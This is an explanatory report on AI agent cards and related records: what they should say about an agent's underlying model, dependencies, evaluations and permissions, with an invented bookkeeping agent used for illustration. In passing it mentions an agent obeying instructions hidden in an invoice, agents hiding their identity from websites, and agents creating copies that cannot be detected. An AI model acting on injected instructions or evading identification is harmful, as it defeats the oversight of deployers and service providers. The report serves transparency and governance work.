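# What an AI agent card should record about the underlying model, its dependencies and its evaluations

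## What an agent card is and what an agent is built from

An agent card is a structured record of facts about an AI agent, for people who must decide whether to trust the agent, admit it to a service, restrict it or investigate it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting through tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent can book a flight on an airline's website, whereas a chatbot would only explain how. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed agent cards in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper on how regulators, companies and the public could learn where agents are used, for what purposes and on whose behalf. Similar records already existed for datasets and models, but agents are harder to document, largely because several organisations tend to contribute to each one, and often none of them has full information about it.

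### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, which is often derived from an earlier model. A developer trains the earlier model, called the base model, on a large body of text. The same developer or another organisation then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. If a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, the model is open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can download it, fine-tune it and, if the licence allows, sell the result under a new name.

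A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around it that supplies prompts, memory, planning steps and access to tools. Chan and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, an early open-source scaffold that takes a broad goal from the user and has the model repeatedly write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and an action. This loop makes the whole system more of an agent without changing the model.

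Tools are the outside systems that the scaffold lets the model use, such as a browser, a database or a company's payment interface. Each tool's provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. When a customer starts the agent, they create an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, goal, permissions and memory. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently because they may have different prompts and sets of tools.

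Developers build the model or the agent, and they include whoever wrote the scaffold. The deployer runs the system and serves it to users. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. The user gives the agent instructions, and a compute provider supplies the hardware. One company may fill several of these roles. By default the deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, but it may choose not to record them, to protect its customers' privacy.

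*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, shows how these roles are divided in practice. Almost all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies and some Chinese developers, the makers of the agents did not own the underlying model. OpenAI builds both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can observe how people use it. The roles are divided among more parties in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to assemble their own workflow agents. OpenAI provides the models, HubSpot provides the software that coordinates them, and the business customer fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need approval. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully inspect what the other contributed. In 9 of the 30 products, the customer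 can choose among models from several providers, so the product as a whole has no single underlying model.

### Records that existed before agents were common

Developers have several formats for describing what they make. A datasheet gives a training dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. A model card gives a model's intended uses, its measured performance under various conditions, and its training and evaluation data. A system card describes a whole product, often several models working together, and the setting in which people use it. An ecosystem graph maps the dependencies among datasets, models and products.

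In practice these documents varied a great deal. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, compared several in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta's model card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web crawl and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its technical report, while the BigScience project published a model card, a detailed dataset card and a technical paper for its model BLOOMZ. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to compare models or to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

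An agent card would have that last problem too, since a blank field can mean either that no information was found or that there is nothing to report. Staufer and colleagues dealt with this in their catalogue by writing "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that there was nothing to report. A reader who has to act on a card needs this distinction.

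A system card could cover an agent, including its scaffold, but only four of the 30 products in the 2025 index had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

### The 2024 proposal

Chan and colleagues start from an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's outputs that shows whether an agent is involved and, optionally, which one. In a request to an online service, the identifier could simply be an extra header. The agent card is additional information that accompanies the identifier, which lets the recipient judge the request and an investigator later trace it to someone responsible.

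The card has three parts. One describes the underlying system, which the developers built and the deployer serves instances from. Another describes the specific instance: how it was created, its goal, tools and permissions, how long it will run, the sector it will work in, how many people it can affect and how severely, and how easily humans can oversee it. The third names the actors, including the user, the developers, the compute provider, the tool providers and any other people the agent has interacted with.

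For the underlying system, the paper's appendix lists four items:

1. "Evaluations of the system's degree of agency". Agency here is the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-range goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to reach them. An image classifier has hardly any, while a system that plans and pays for a holiday on the strength of a one-line request has a good deal.
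2. "Evaluations of the system's generality", where generality means "its ability to accomplish a broad array of tasks to some specified performance threshold". Software that can only read invoices is narrow. A system that also writes code, drafts contracts and searches the web, all to an acceptable standard, is far more general.
3. "Red flags", such as previous incidents or the "results of previous dangerous capabilities and alignment evaluations". A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a network. An alignment evaluation tests whether a system tends to act against its instructions or its developers' intentions.
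4. "Dependencies of the agent, such as with an ecosystem graph", for example whether the agent is a fine-tuned variant of another model. Dependencies are the models, datasets and services that went into the agent or on which it relies. With a list of them, someone who learns of a fault in one component can find the agents that may share it.

The paper offers these as candidates. Its appendix is headed "potential information", and it calls for more research before anyone puts the measures into effect. Its two lists also differ a little. The shorter one, in the body of the paper, includes training methods and data, which the appendix drops, but does not single out agency or generality. According to the paper, a fuller card would probably be more intrusive to compile and take more expertise to read. It suggests that the amount of detail should rise with the risk of the agent's activity.

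A more consequential inconsistency concerns the scaffold. In the body of the paper, Chan and colleagues include the scaffold, with its memory and planning mechanisms, among the facts about the specific instance. The appendix omits it from the list for the instance and counts the developers of "any scaffolding" among the developers of the underlying system. This leaves the boundary between the two parts unsettled, which affects what a vendor has to test. Suppose a vendor wraps a bought-in model in its own planning loop and sells the package. If the loop belongs to the instance, the vendor can fill in all four items with results for the bare model, probably copied from the model developer's system card. If the loop belongs to the underlying system, those results don't cover what the vendor sells, and the vendor has to run its own tests.

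The appendix's account seems better for finished products. It treats the underlying system as the model or models plus any scaffold the developers supply, and anything a user adds later as part of the instance. This does not settle every case. When the customer chooses the model, for example, part of the underlying system is not determined until someone starts an instance.

### Other things called agent cards

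The name has spread since 2024, mostly in the same documentary sense. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the entries in a public catalogue of 67 agents. Each entry has 33 fields, including one for the "backend model", which the researchers filled in from public information and correspondence with developers. These cards are on a website and describe products, whereas the card in the 2024 proposal would accompany a particular agent's requests. The index puts different releases and configurations of a product under one entry, so a version that runs on Claude would share its card with a version that runs on GPT. That is reasonable in a market survey, but a shared card would be of limited help to somebody who has to decide about one running copy.

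*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports the views of business practitioners who wanted something similar, an agent card that works like a nutrition label. Besides the basic facts, they asked for the agent's tools, its level of autonomy and evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent can access only the data and tools it needs, not everything its human user can access. *AGENT-O* (2026) adapts the idea to healthcare, with fields for model identity, tools, memory, versions and dependencies. It also assesses the reporting in 279 papers on health-related agents. The results explicitly do not measure how well or how safely the agents work, and an agent with a complete card can still be a bad one.

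The term "agent card" has a different meaning in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. In A2A, an agent card is a file that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, defines it as "a self-describing manifest for an agent". According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Staufer and colleagues found support for A2A in 6 of their 30 agents, and all six were business platforms. This kind of card is closer to a trade directory entry than to a safety record, so the name "A2A agent card" helps distinguish it from the kind this report discusses.

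### An invented example: the bookkeeping agent

The companies and models in this example are invented. Company C sells a bookkeeping agent to small businesses. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, keeps the ledger and, if the customer allows it, pays suppliers. C wrote the agent's scaffold but did not train a model. The scaffold calls model B, which another firm made by fine-tuning the open-weight model A. That firm trained B partly on the outputs of a stronger model, D, which is a fairly cheap way to pass on some of D's skills. C now wants its agent to use a bank's payment service, and the bank must decide whether to allow it.

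Chan and colleagues have situations of this sort in mind. They suggest that financial institutions could restrict access for agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, and that a service provider could reject a request that comes without guarantees about the agent's security. The bank's difficulty is that the relevant knowledge lies with other people:

| Party | Part in the agent | What it is placed to know |
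|---|---|---|
| Developer of A | Trained A and published the weights | A's training data and test results, though perhaps not who has built on A |
| Developer of D | Trained D and sells access to it | D's test results, and possibly nothing about B |
| Developer of B | Fine-tuned A, partly on D's outputs | Where B came from, and any tests of B |
| Company C | Wrote the scaffold and serves the agent | The scaffold, the tools and the product's past failures; about B, only what B's developer disclosed |
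| C's customer | Uses one instance | The goal, the permissions and the spending limit |
| The bank | Provides the payment service | The requests that reach it |

Before it agrees, the bank would want answers to questions like these:

- How far does the agent go without a person's approval, and can it start a payment that nobody specifically asked for?
- What can it do besides bookkeeping, if someone hijacks it or a customer puts it to another use?
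- Has this agent, or any other product built on B or A, caused losses or given way to an attacker?
- Has anyone tested for dangerous capabilities, or for a tendency to act against instructions? If so, did they test B alone, or B inside C's scaffold with the payment tools connected?
- Which models does the agent descend from, and would a flaw that somebody finds in A or D next month affect it?
- If C replaces B with another model, will the bank hear of it before the next payment?
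- Who supplied each answer, and can the bank check it without taking C's word?
- Which answers would C, or the developers behind it, give only in confidence?

The bank will also ask whose money the agent is spending and how much it may spend, but those facts describe the instance and the actors.

It has some reason to keep the list short. Each question takes C time and money to answer, and C may have to get the answer from a firm that has no obligation to it. Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, users may feel strong pressure to choose those deployers, even if their agents don't suit the work. A bank that demands more than a small vendor can supply could be left with only agents from a few large companies.

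## The case for a full safety record of the underlying system

The bank in the bookkeeping example has to weigh the value of each answer against the burden on Company C of supplying it. Chan and colleagues lean towards asking for a lot of information, because agents can reduce human involvement. When a clerk prepares a payment and a manager approves it, two people have a chance to notice a mistake. An agent can make several large payments in quick succession before anyone checks them. It also depends less on its user's expertise, so an untrained user can attempt things that they couldn't do by hand. The bank therefore can't rely on human review or the user's expertise as much as it can with a human customer.

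People who delegate work have long had ways of checking on it. The paper mentions performance reviews for employees, audits for company managers and freedom-of-information requests for governments. An agent card would be a modest addition to these.

The paper doesn't explain why facts about the underlying system should matter to someone who deals with a single instance, but the reason is that a new instance has no history. If C's customer started it two minutes ago, the bank can learn its goal and spending limit but not how it tends to behave. The underlying system may have run for thousands of customers, and its developers may have tested it for months, so the system's record is the closest the bank can get to a track record for the instance.

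### What the four facts would change

The four items are degree of agency, generality, red flags and dependencies. The paper gives few worked examples, so it helps to apply the items to the bookkeeping agent and consider how three different readers would use them.

The bank is a tool provider, and it decides in advance what access to give the agent. If the agent has a high degree of agency, the bank might insist that a person confirm any payment above a certain sum. If the agent only prepares payments for a person to release, the bank's ordinary checks on that person may be enough. The agent's generality affects how tightly the bank should restrict its access. An attacker gains little by taking over a program that can only read invoices, but could use a system that also writes code and searches the web to launch further attacks. A red flag, such as a test in which the agent obeyed instructions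 hidden in an invoice, could be reason enough to refuse it. Dependencies matter mainly after the bank has let the agent in. If the bank knows that the agent runs on model B, and that B descends from model A, it can lower the agent's limits on the day somebody reports a fault in A.

Regulators usually have to decide which kinds of agent need closer supervision, rather than rule on a single agent, and the ratings of agency and generality would help them do this. Generality also affects which agency should regulate an agent, since one agent may offer both financial and legal services, which different agencies oversee. Results on dangerous capabilities would show whether a system could help untrained people do severe harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons, and that might justify limits on who can use it. Regulators could also add up the dependencies listed on many cards to see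 how much a sector relies on one model.

The paper does give an example for the investigator, in which members of the public complain about an agent that runs financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can match it to a card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. That step needs only the deployer's name, which belongs in the part of the card on actors. The facts about the underlying system become useful later. Suppose C's agent has paid a forged invoice. A list of past incidents would show whether this had happened to other customers, which would help the investigator judge the likely cause and whether C should have fixed it already. The dependencies show the investigator where to look (C's scaffold, B and A) and which other products to warn about. A rating of the agent's degree of agency adds little at this stage, because the investigator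 can see from activity logs what the agent did on its own that day.

So red flags and dependencies are of some use to all three readers. The two ratings mainly help those who must set rules before anything goes wrong.

### Agents that share a model

The case for recording dependencies is perhaps the strongest. Agents built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that many products use) may share its vulnerabilities and ways of failing. Chan and colleagues warn that if such agents are widely used, this could cause system-wide harm, which examining the agents one at a time would not predict.

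Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 vendors' agents have access to the bank, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. The bank should expect one failure every two days on average. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will fail on the same day about once in 19 years. Suppose instead that every failure comes from one fault in a model that all 50 share. The average number of failures is the same, but all 50 agents fail together three or four times a year. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a bank without a record of dependencies can't tell where its own agents fall.

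The market seems concentrated enough for this to matter. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They note that price changes, service outages or safety regressions in one model could affect many products at once. They also see a possible benefit, since evaluators could focus on a handful of models.

However, so few model families are in use that a model entry of just "GPT" would hardly distinguish one agent from another, and a warning about GPT would cover a large part of the market. The entry becomes useful when it gives the exact version.

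Chan and colleagues say that agents *could* share a model's failures, but they do not measure how often a fault survives fine-tuning or a new scaffold. They also note that an agent can call copies of itself, or train or program another agent, and that there is no established method for detecting this. A card that C writes at release cannot list dependencies that arise while the agent is running.

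### The limits the authors set

If cards for riskier activities are to be more detailed, somebody has to decide which agents are high-risk. The paper suggests judging them by their field of use or their evaluation results. Financial trading is its example of a field where monitoring should perhaps be at least as strict as it is for human traders. Using evaluation results is somewhat circular, since a vendor that has run no evaluations has no results that could mark its agent as high-risk. Either some minimum of testing would have to come first, or agents would have to be classified mostly by field of use.

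Chan and colleagues treat the loss of privacy as a serious drawback. If agents take over much of what people now do for themselves, information about the agents will amount to information about their users, and governments or deployers could abuse it. They propose giving each reader the least access that serves its purpose, for instance summary statistics instead of individual records. They cite the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying details for traders above a certain threshold.

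This problem arises mostly from the parts of the card that describe the instance and the actors. Test results for model B contain no information about C's customers. This supports including the four items, although developers may object to some of them to protect commercial secrets.

The paper does not recommend immediate adoption, and it concedes that visibility is not enough by itself, because the people whom agents harm may lack the power to do anything about it. It also concentrates on agents already in use, because tests before release cannot account for what users and deployers do afterwards, such as connecting new tools. By that reasoning, a pre-release test result on a card is provisional, even if the test was good.

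### Tail numbers for agents

The bank can use a card only if it can connect the card to the agent it is dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might be done. An ID, as the paper defines it, contains an identifier, which is a unique string for one instance, and attributes, which are any useful facts about that instance or others like it.

The proposed agent ID is modelled on an aircraft's tail number. A tail number identifies one particular aircraft, such as a single Boeing 747, and links to its incident and maintenance history, which regulators and operators can use to judge its safety. It can also link to records on the aircraft's systems and sub-systems, so someone making a decision about a single aircraft can also draw on what is known about the type. An agent's ID would likewise link the instance to the system card, and to incidents at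 whatever level is useful: this instance, this user, one dated version of the system, or all versions.

The comparison with aircraft is helpful but loose, because an aircraft flies for decades and an instance, as the paper defines it, is roughly one chat session. For now, most instances would have little to record, so an agent's ID would consist largely of facts about the underlying system. The paper suggests incident records for individual instances only if future systems persist for longer.

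Models are also much easier to alter than aircraft. The paper proposes that a fine-tuned system get a new identifier linked to the original system's. This would work where a deployer offers fine-tuning as a service and can see it happen. In the bookkeeping example, B's developer downloaded A's weights and trained B elsewhere, so A's developer would have no opportunity to create the link. The scheme also provides no link from B to D, whose outputs were used to train B. A description of the fine-tuning data may also reveal information that customers expect to remain confidential.

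Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes for a first version: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The list in *Visibility into AI Agents* also included incidents, as well as test results, which would presumably now go in the system card. Degree of agency and generality no longer have their own entries.

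According to the paper, existing cryptographic methods could assure the bank that nobody altered the ID in transit, that it came from its claimed author, and that it belongs to this instance. The paper does not address whether the author is trustworthy or whether the attributes are accurate. The bank could therefore be confident that C wrote the card without knowing whether the card was accurate.

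*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent ID as one part of agent infrastructure, which it defines as shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with the world, as traffic lights and roundabouts do for drivers. Three parts of this infrastructure concern attribution. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Certification covers making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access or how much autonomy someone has authorised it to exercise. The agent ID holds the resulting certificates and other information.

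Revocation would improve on a static card. If C replaced model B, a certifier could withdraw the certificate, and the bank would learn of the change when it next checked. However, the same paper contains a reason to give IDs a lower priority. An ID helps only if other parties recognise it, whereas a way to undo an agent's mistakes is useful even if few organisations adopt it. Chan and colleagues take no position on which to build first.

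### The AI Agent Index as a trial

The two editions of the AI Agent Index are the closest thing to a trial of the 2024 proposal. For each edition, researchers filled in cards for real products and counted the information they could not find. Several researchers worked on both the Index and the proposal.

The first edition, which Casper and colleagues published in February 2025, is the catalogue of 67 agents with 33 fields each. It describes them as they stood at the end of 2024. The researchers asked each developer to correct its draft card, and 36% replied. Developers proved fairly open about how their systems worked. Of the 67 systems, 47 (70.1%) had public documentation and 33 (49.3%) had public code. Safety was another matter:

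- 13 systems (19.4%) had a public safety policy.
- 5 systems (7.5%) had public information on internal safety evaluations.
- 6 systems (9%) had public information on external ones.

Most of the systems that had undergone formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies.

In the second edition, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues covered fewer agents in more depth. They selected 30 agents from 95 candidates using three sets of criteria. To count as agentic, a candidate had to be able to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change its environment, and cope with loosely specified tasks. It needed at least one sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills,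 and general-purpose.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields per agent from public sources. Four of these fields record only why the agent qualified, such as its search volume. Each researcher covered one group of fields for every agent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. The team also wrote to the companies. 23% responded in some form, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

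This produced 1,350 entries, and the researchers found no information for 227 of them. Most of these gaps concerned safety. Each agent has eight safety fields, which makes 240 entries, and 135 of those (56%) had no public information, compared with about 8% of all other entries. Business platforms had the highest share of safety entries missing, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. The researchers found information on all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but on only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent.

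The entries on testing are the most relevant to the 2024 list. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Third-party testing was documented for three agents, and there was no information on it for 23. The paper does not explain how it classified the other four. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks, so some developers were more willing to report on capabilities than on safety.

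These figures look better than the first edition's, since five agents in 30 is a larger share than five in 67. But they are weak evidence of progress, because the second edition favours prominent products from wealthy companies, leaves out most of the academic projects, and keeps only nine fields unaltered. Most entries on safety testing were empty even for these products, which is more telling.

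Staufer and colleagues say in their findings and discussion that four of the 30 agents have their own system card, but their case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, leaving out Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The difference may come from what qualifies. The sample entry for Claude Code cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, because it has a section on the misuse of agents. Someone who wants a safety document about the product itself would probably not accept that. The safest figure is therefore "at most four of 30".

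Neither edition tests the whole of the 2024 list, as a comparison of the fields shows:

| Item in the 2024 proposal | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of agency | A condition for inclusion, with no field | A condition for inclusion, and a field for level of autonomy |
| Generality | A condition for inclusion, with no field | A condition for inclusion, with no field |
| Past incidents | No field | A field, with known incidents or reported concerns for eight agents |
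| Safety tests | Fields for internal evaluations and external red-teaming | Fields for the risks tested, internal results and third-party testing |
| Dependencies | The backend model | The model or choice of models, with the version if available |

The entry on dependencies goes back only one step in both editions. A card for C's agent would name model B but have no field for A or D.

The second edition's rules create a less visible gap. Staufer and colleagues told their annotators to record the safety features of the agent and leave out those of the underlying model. Tests of a foundation model alone did not normally count. They had a good reason, because a buyer may take false comfort from documents about the model when the risk depends on tools, memory and planning. But the 2024 proposal asks for evaluations of the underlying system, which includes the model. An agent that runs on a GPT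 model could have an empty entry for internal safety results in the Index even though OpenAI had published a long system card for the model. The figure of 25 in 30 therefore shows how rarely vendors publish tests of the finished agent, but not how many could have filled in a card with results for the model.

The Index also differs from the proposal because outside researchers wrote its cards from public sources, whereas a developer filling in its own card could draw on internal files. No bank or website used an Index entry to decide whether to admit an agent as part of the exercise. The Index is good evidence of what companies publish, but it doesn't show whether a card would change anyone's decision.

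### Cards that nobody fills in or reads

The Index results are roughly what a sceptic about voluntary cards would predict. A vendor with good test results has a reason to publish them, and one with poor results, or none, can leave the entry blank. Casper and colleagues also worried that developers might satisfy an index with perfunctory and selective disclosure, which is partly why they declined to turn their cards into a scoring system.

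Chan and colleagues answer that tool providers can supply the missing incentive. If a bank or booking site admits only agents with an identifier and its accompanying information, vendors will want to provide them. They see voluntary standards as a way to learn where such measures help before they become law, but acknowledge that the standards would not reach malicious users or be followed by everyone. They also suggest that courts or regulators could consider compliance when deciding a user's liability. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends gentler pressure, with services still admitting agents without an ID but limiting how many requests they can make.

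Both papers cite HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections to websites, as an encouraging precedent. It became the norm without a central enforcer, after browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it and a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, began issuing the necessary certificates free and automatically. The precedent is fair for identifiers but weaker for test results, because C would have to pay for a proper evaluation of its agent and might not like the outcome.

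Tool providers also need to know when the caller is an agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can avoid the interface meant for software and use a website as a person would, although they expect many developers to prefer the official interface for its convenience. Six of the 30 agents in the Index already present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Seven publish stable details that a website could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

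Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete card may go unread, since internet users sometimes ignore signs that a site is untrustworthy. They suggest that software could read the card and act on it, as browsers do when they reject an invalid certificate. They add that readers could misinterpret evaluation results and that a card can go out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. Regular audits might catch such lapses.

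Even an audited record would be hard for software to act on automatically. A browser checks whether a certificate is valid, which has a yes-or-no answer. The bank's software would need a rule for how much generality, or how many past incidents, should disqualify an agent, and Chan and colleagues say it is still unclear what information would justify turning an agent away.

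## The case for a leaner card: a service description or a list of components

Software can act on fields with definite values, such as an address, a permission or a version number. Several groups want an agent's card to consist mostly of such facts, though they disagree about which ones. The A2A protocol's designers want the card to describe a service and how to call it. People who supervise agents inside large companies, and some security researchers, care most about what an agent is allowed to do. Cybersecurity agencies ask for a list of components. These groups leave test results to other documents, though they mostly don't dismiss them.

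### The A2A agent card

An A2A agent card holds the details one company's agent needs before it can hand a task to another company's agent. It is written in JSON, a text format that software can read. An agent publishes the file at a fixed path on its domain, though some clients get it from a registry instead. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organisations support the A2A protocol.

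The required fields, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists them, are:

- the agent's name, description and version
- its interfaces, each with an address, a message format and a protocol version
- its capabilities, meaning optional features of the protocol, such as sending a reply piece by piece
- the types of input and output it handles by default
- its skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and tags

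The optional fields cover the provider, a link to documentation, login methods, digital signatures and an icon. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* also describes Google's trimmed version, which has five required fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills.

The card has no standard field for the underlying model, test results or incidents. The version number refers to the agent, and Company C would decide whether replacing model B counts as a new version. C could mention B in the free-text description, but the bank's software couldn't rely on finding it there. Storyteq, a marketing-software company that uses these cards for its own agents, warns developers in its documentation not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model. It controls access to tools separately, through a key that it gives each agent.

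The designers left these things out on purpose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "opaque execution", which means that agents cooperate using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. A company can therefore offer an agent without revealing its prompts or suppliers. It can also change the model without breaking its customers' software, as long as the skills and the interface stay the same. For a caller that only wants an invoice matched to an order, this is good engineering. But the bank wants to know when the model changes, and an opaque service lets C change it without telling anybody.

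The principle doesn't require agents to disclose their internals, but C may still do so. The protocol offers two ways. One is an extension, an addition to the protocol that an agent lists among its capabilities. An extension has its own identifier and can carry extra data, so a group of banks could define one for the model's name and version, with links to test reports and incident records. The difficulty is getting vendors and banks to agree on what the fields mean, because software can't use the data in an extension it doesn't recognise. The other is an extended card, which an agent can provide to clients that have logged in, according to Google Cloud's documentation. C could name its model there and keep the name out of the public file.

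C can also sign the card, though signing is optional. It uses a private key to compute a signature from the card's contents, and the bank checks the result with the matching public key. As with an agent ID, this can show who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true. The bank also needs a trustworthy way to learn that the key is C's. If C signed a card on Monday and replaced B on Tuesday, the signature would still be valid.

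An A2A agent card also doesn't quite fit the bank's case, because it describes a remote agent to a client that might call it, and here C's agent is calling the bank's payment service. The bank could download C's card, but none of the standard fields ties the card to a particular incoming request. To make that connection, the bank would need something like the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

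### What the agent may do

A list of software dependencies might show that an agent uses a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email outside the company without approval. Dutta and Moharir (2026) use this example in *AgentRiskBOM* to argue that a security record for an agent should centre on its authority: what it can access, remember, change and delegate, and whether its logs would let someone reconstruct its actions.

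The proposed record, also called AgentRiskBOM, has ten groups of fields. They cover the agent's identity, its model, prompts, tools, memory and data, the software that coordinates it, its autonomy, its dealings with other agents, its logs, and the origin of the record itself. For C's agent, the record would show that it has a payment tool, what that tool can change, how broad its login credentials are, which payments need a person's approval, and whether anyone can stop it in an emergency. The record also names the model and its version, and links to a separate bill of materials for the model's history.

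The best argument for this approach is that an agent's authority can change while everything underneath it stays the same. Suppose C's customer connects the agent to the payroll system and switches off the approval step. Model B and any earlier test results for it are unchanged, but a mistake could now do far more damage. Dutta and Moharir call this "agentic authority drift". They also argue that a benchmark serves a different purpose from their record, because it measures behaviour on selected tasks, whereas someone about to connect an agent to a particular system needs to know how that agent is set up.

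The format was tested by filling in records for 13 documented open-source agents, including AutoGPT, OpenHands and CrewAI. All 13 records fitted the schema, and average completeness was above 75% for each of the three types of agent in the sample. So public documentation is enough to fill in most of a record, at least for open-source projects. A commercial vendor's credentials and approval rules may be harder for outsiders to find.

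The AgentRiskBOM paper's comparison with other formats is weaker evidence. It scores four kinds of bill of materials on 16 features, and AgentRiskBOM gets 14 points, against 1 for an ordinary software bill of materials and 1.5 and 2 for two kinds designed for AI. But AgentRiskBOM was designed to include 13 of the 16 features, and it gets full marks on all 13. Two of these, a comparison of versions and a score for forensic readiness, are outputs of the paper's own software. On the other three features (software dependencies, model metadata and the origin of datasets), AgentRiskBOM gets 1 point, no better than the ordinary software bill of materials and worse than both AI formats. The scores show that the formats serve different purposes, but they don't show that one is better.

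A similar caution applies to the test with 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 20.9% for a typical AI bill of materials and 10.5% for a software one. "Visible" means the record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. Dutta and Moharir chose the categories and decided which fields each one required, and they say they didn't test whether any attack would succeed.

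The test of drift is more useful to the bank. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, disabling logs or removing an approval step, and their software identified all 33 correctly. A perfect score is unsurprising because comparing two structured files is easy, but it means the bank could automate the check. The check only works if C publishes a new record when something changes and the record is accurate.

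The bank should probably ask for the permissions and ignore any overall score. Seven of the 13 agents had considerable autonomy and tools in the higher risk tiers, yet the scoring formula put only one in its "High" band. A second formula ranked the agents in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but gave them the same label only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir accept that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels.

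Some evidence also suggests that people who manage agents want this kind of record. *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, whose two authors work at the AI governance company Credo AI, draws on ten interviews with practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. Several worries raised in the interviews had little to do with the model. In an example from a healthcare company, an employee who is allowed to see patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, and the colleague can then get at the records by asking the agent. Practitioners asked for evidence of least privilege because of this problem, which neither a better model nor a longer model card would fix.

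The interviewees also wanted the card to name the agent's owner and developer. They asked for dependency graphs too, but these would map the tools and other agents that an agent deals with, including those two or three steps away. Chan and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the models from which an agent's model descends. A company could satisfy the interviewees with a graph that has no entry for model A.

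In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The published survey results cover such safeguards, so the evidence of demand for cards comes from the ten interviews. The authors' employer also has a commercial interest in the subject, and the paper recommends that governance platforms generate the cards automatically. That is feasible inside one company, which can read the permissions from its own systems, but the bank would have to rely on C's account of most of them.

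The same priorities appear in a bill before the US Congress, the AI INSIGHT Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill's sponsor wants federal agencies to know which agents run on their networks, give every agent only the access it needs, monitor its actions and be able to stop it. The article's summary of the bill mentions no requirement to identify an agent's underlying model.

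The permissions view has a large practical advantage for the bank. The bank issues the credentials for its own payment service, so it can cap the agent's payments whatever is on the card. But it can't see the agent's other tools, which also affect the risk. If the agent reads incoming email, for example, attackers have another way to reach it.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software and how they relate to one another. By 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held that these lists should include AI models and their dependencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces how that idea gained support from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies.

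SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for these lists, and both can describe models as well as ordinary software. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, an informal proposal for checking such lists, shows that this component can contain a model card with the model's parameters and considerations for its use, and that datasets appear as components of the type "data". CycloneDX records ancestry in its "pedigree" section, where C could enter model A as an ancestor of model B.

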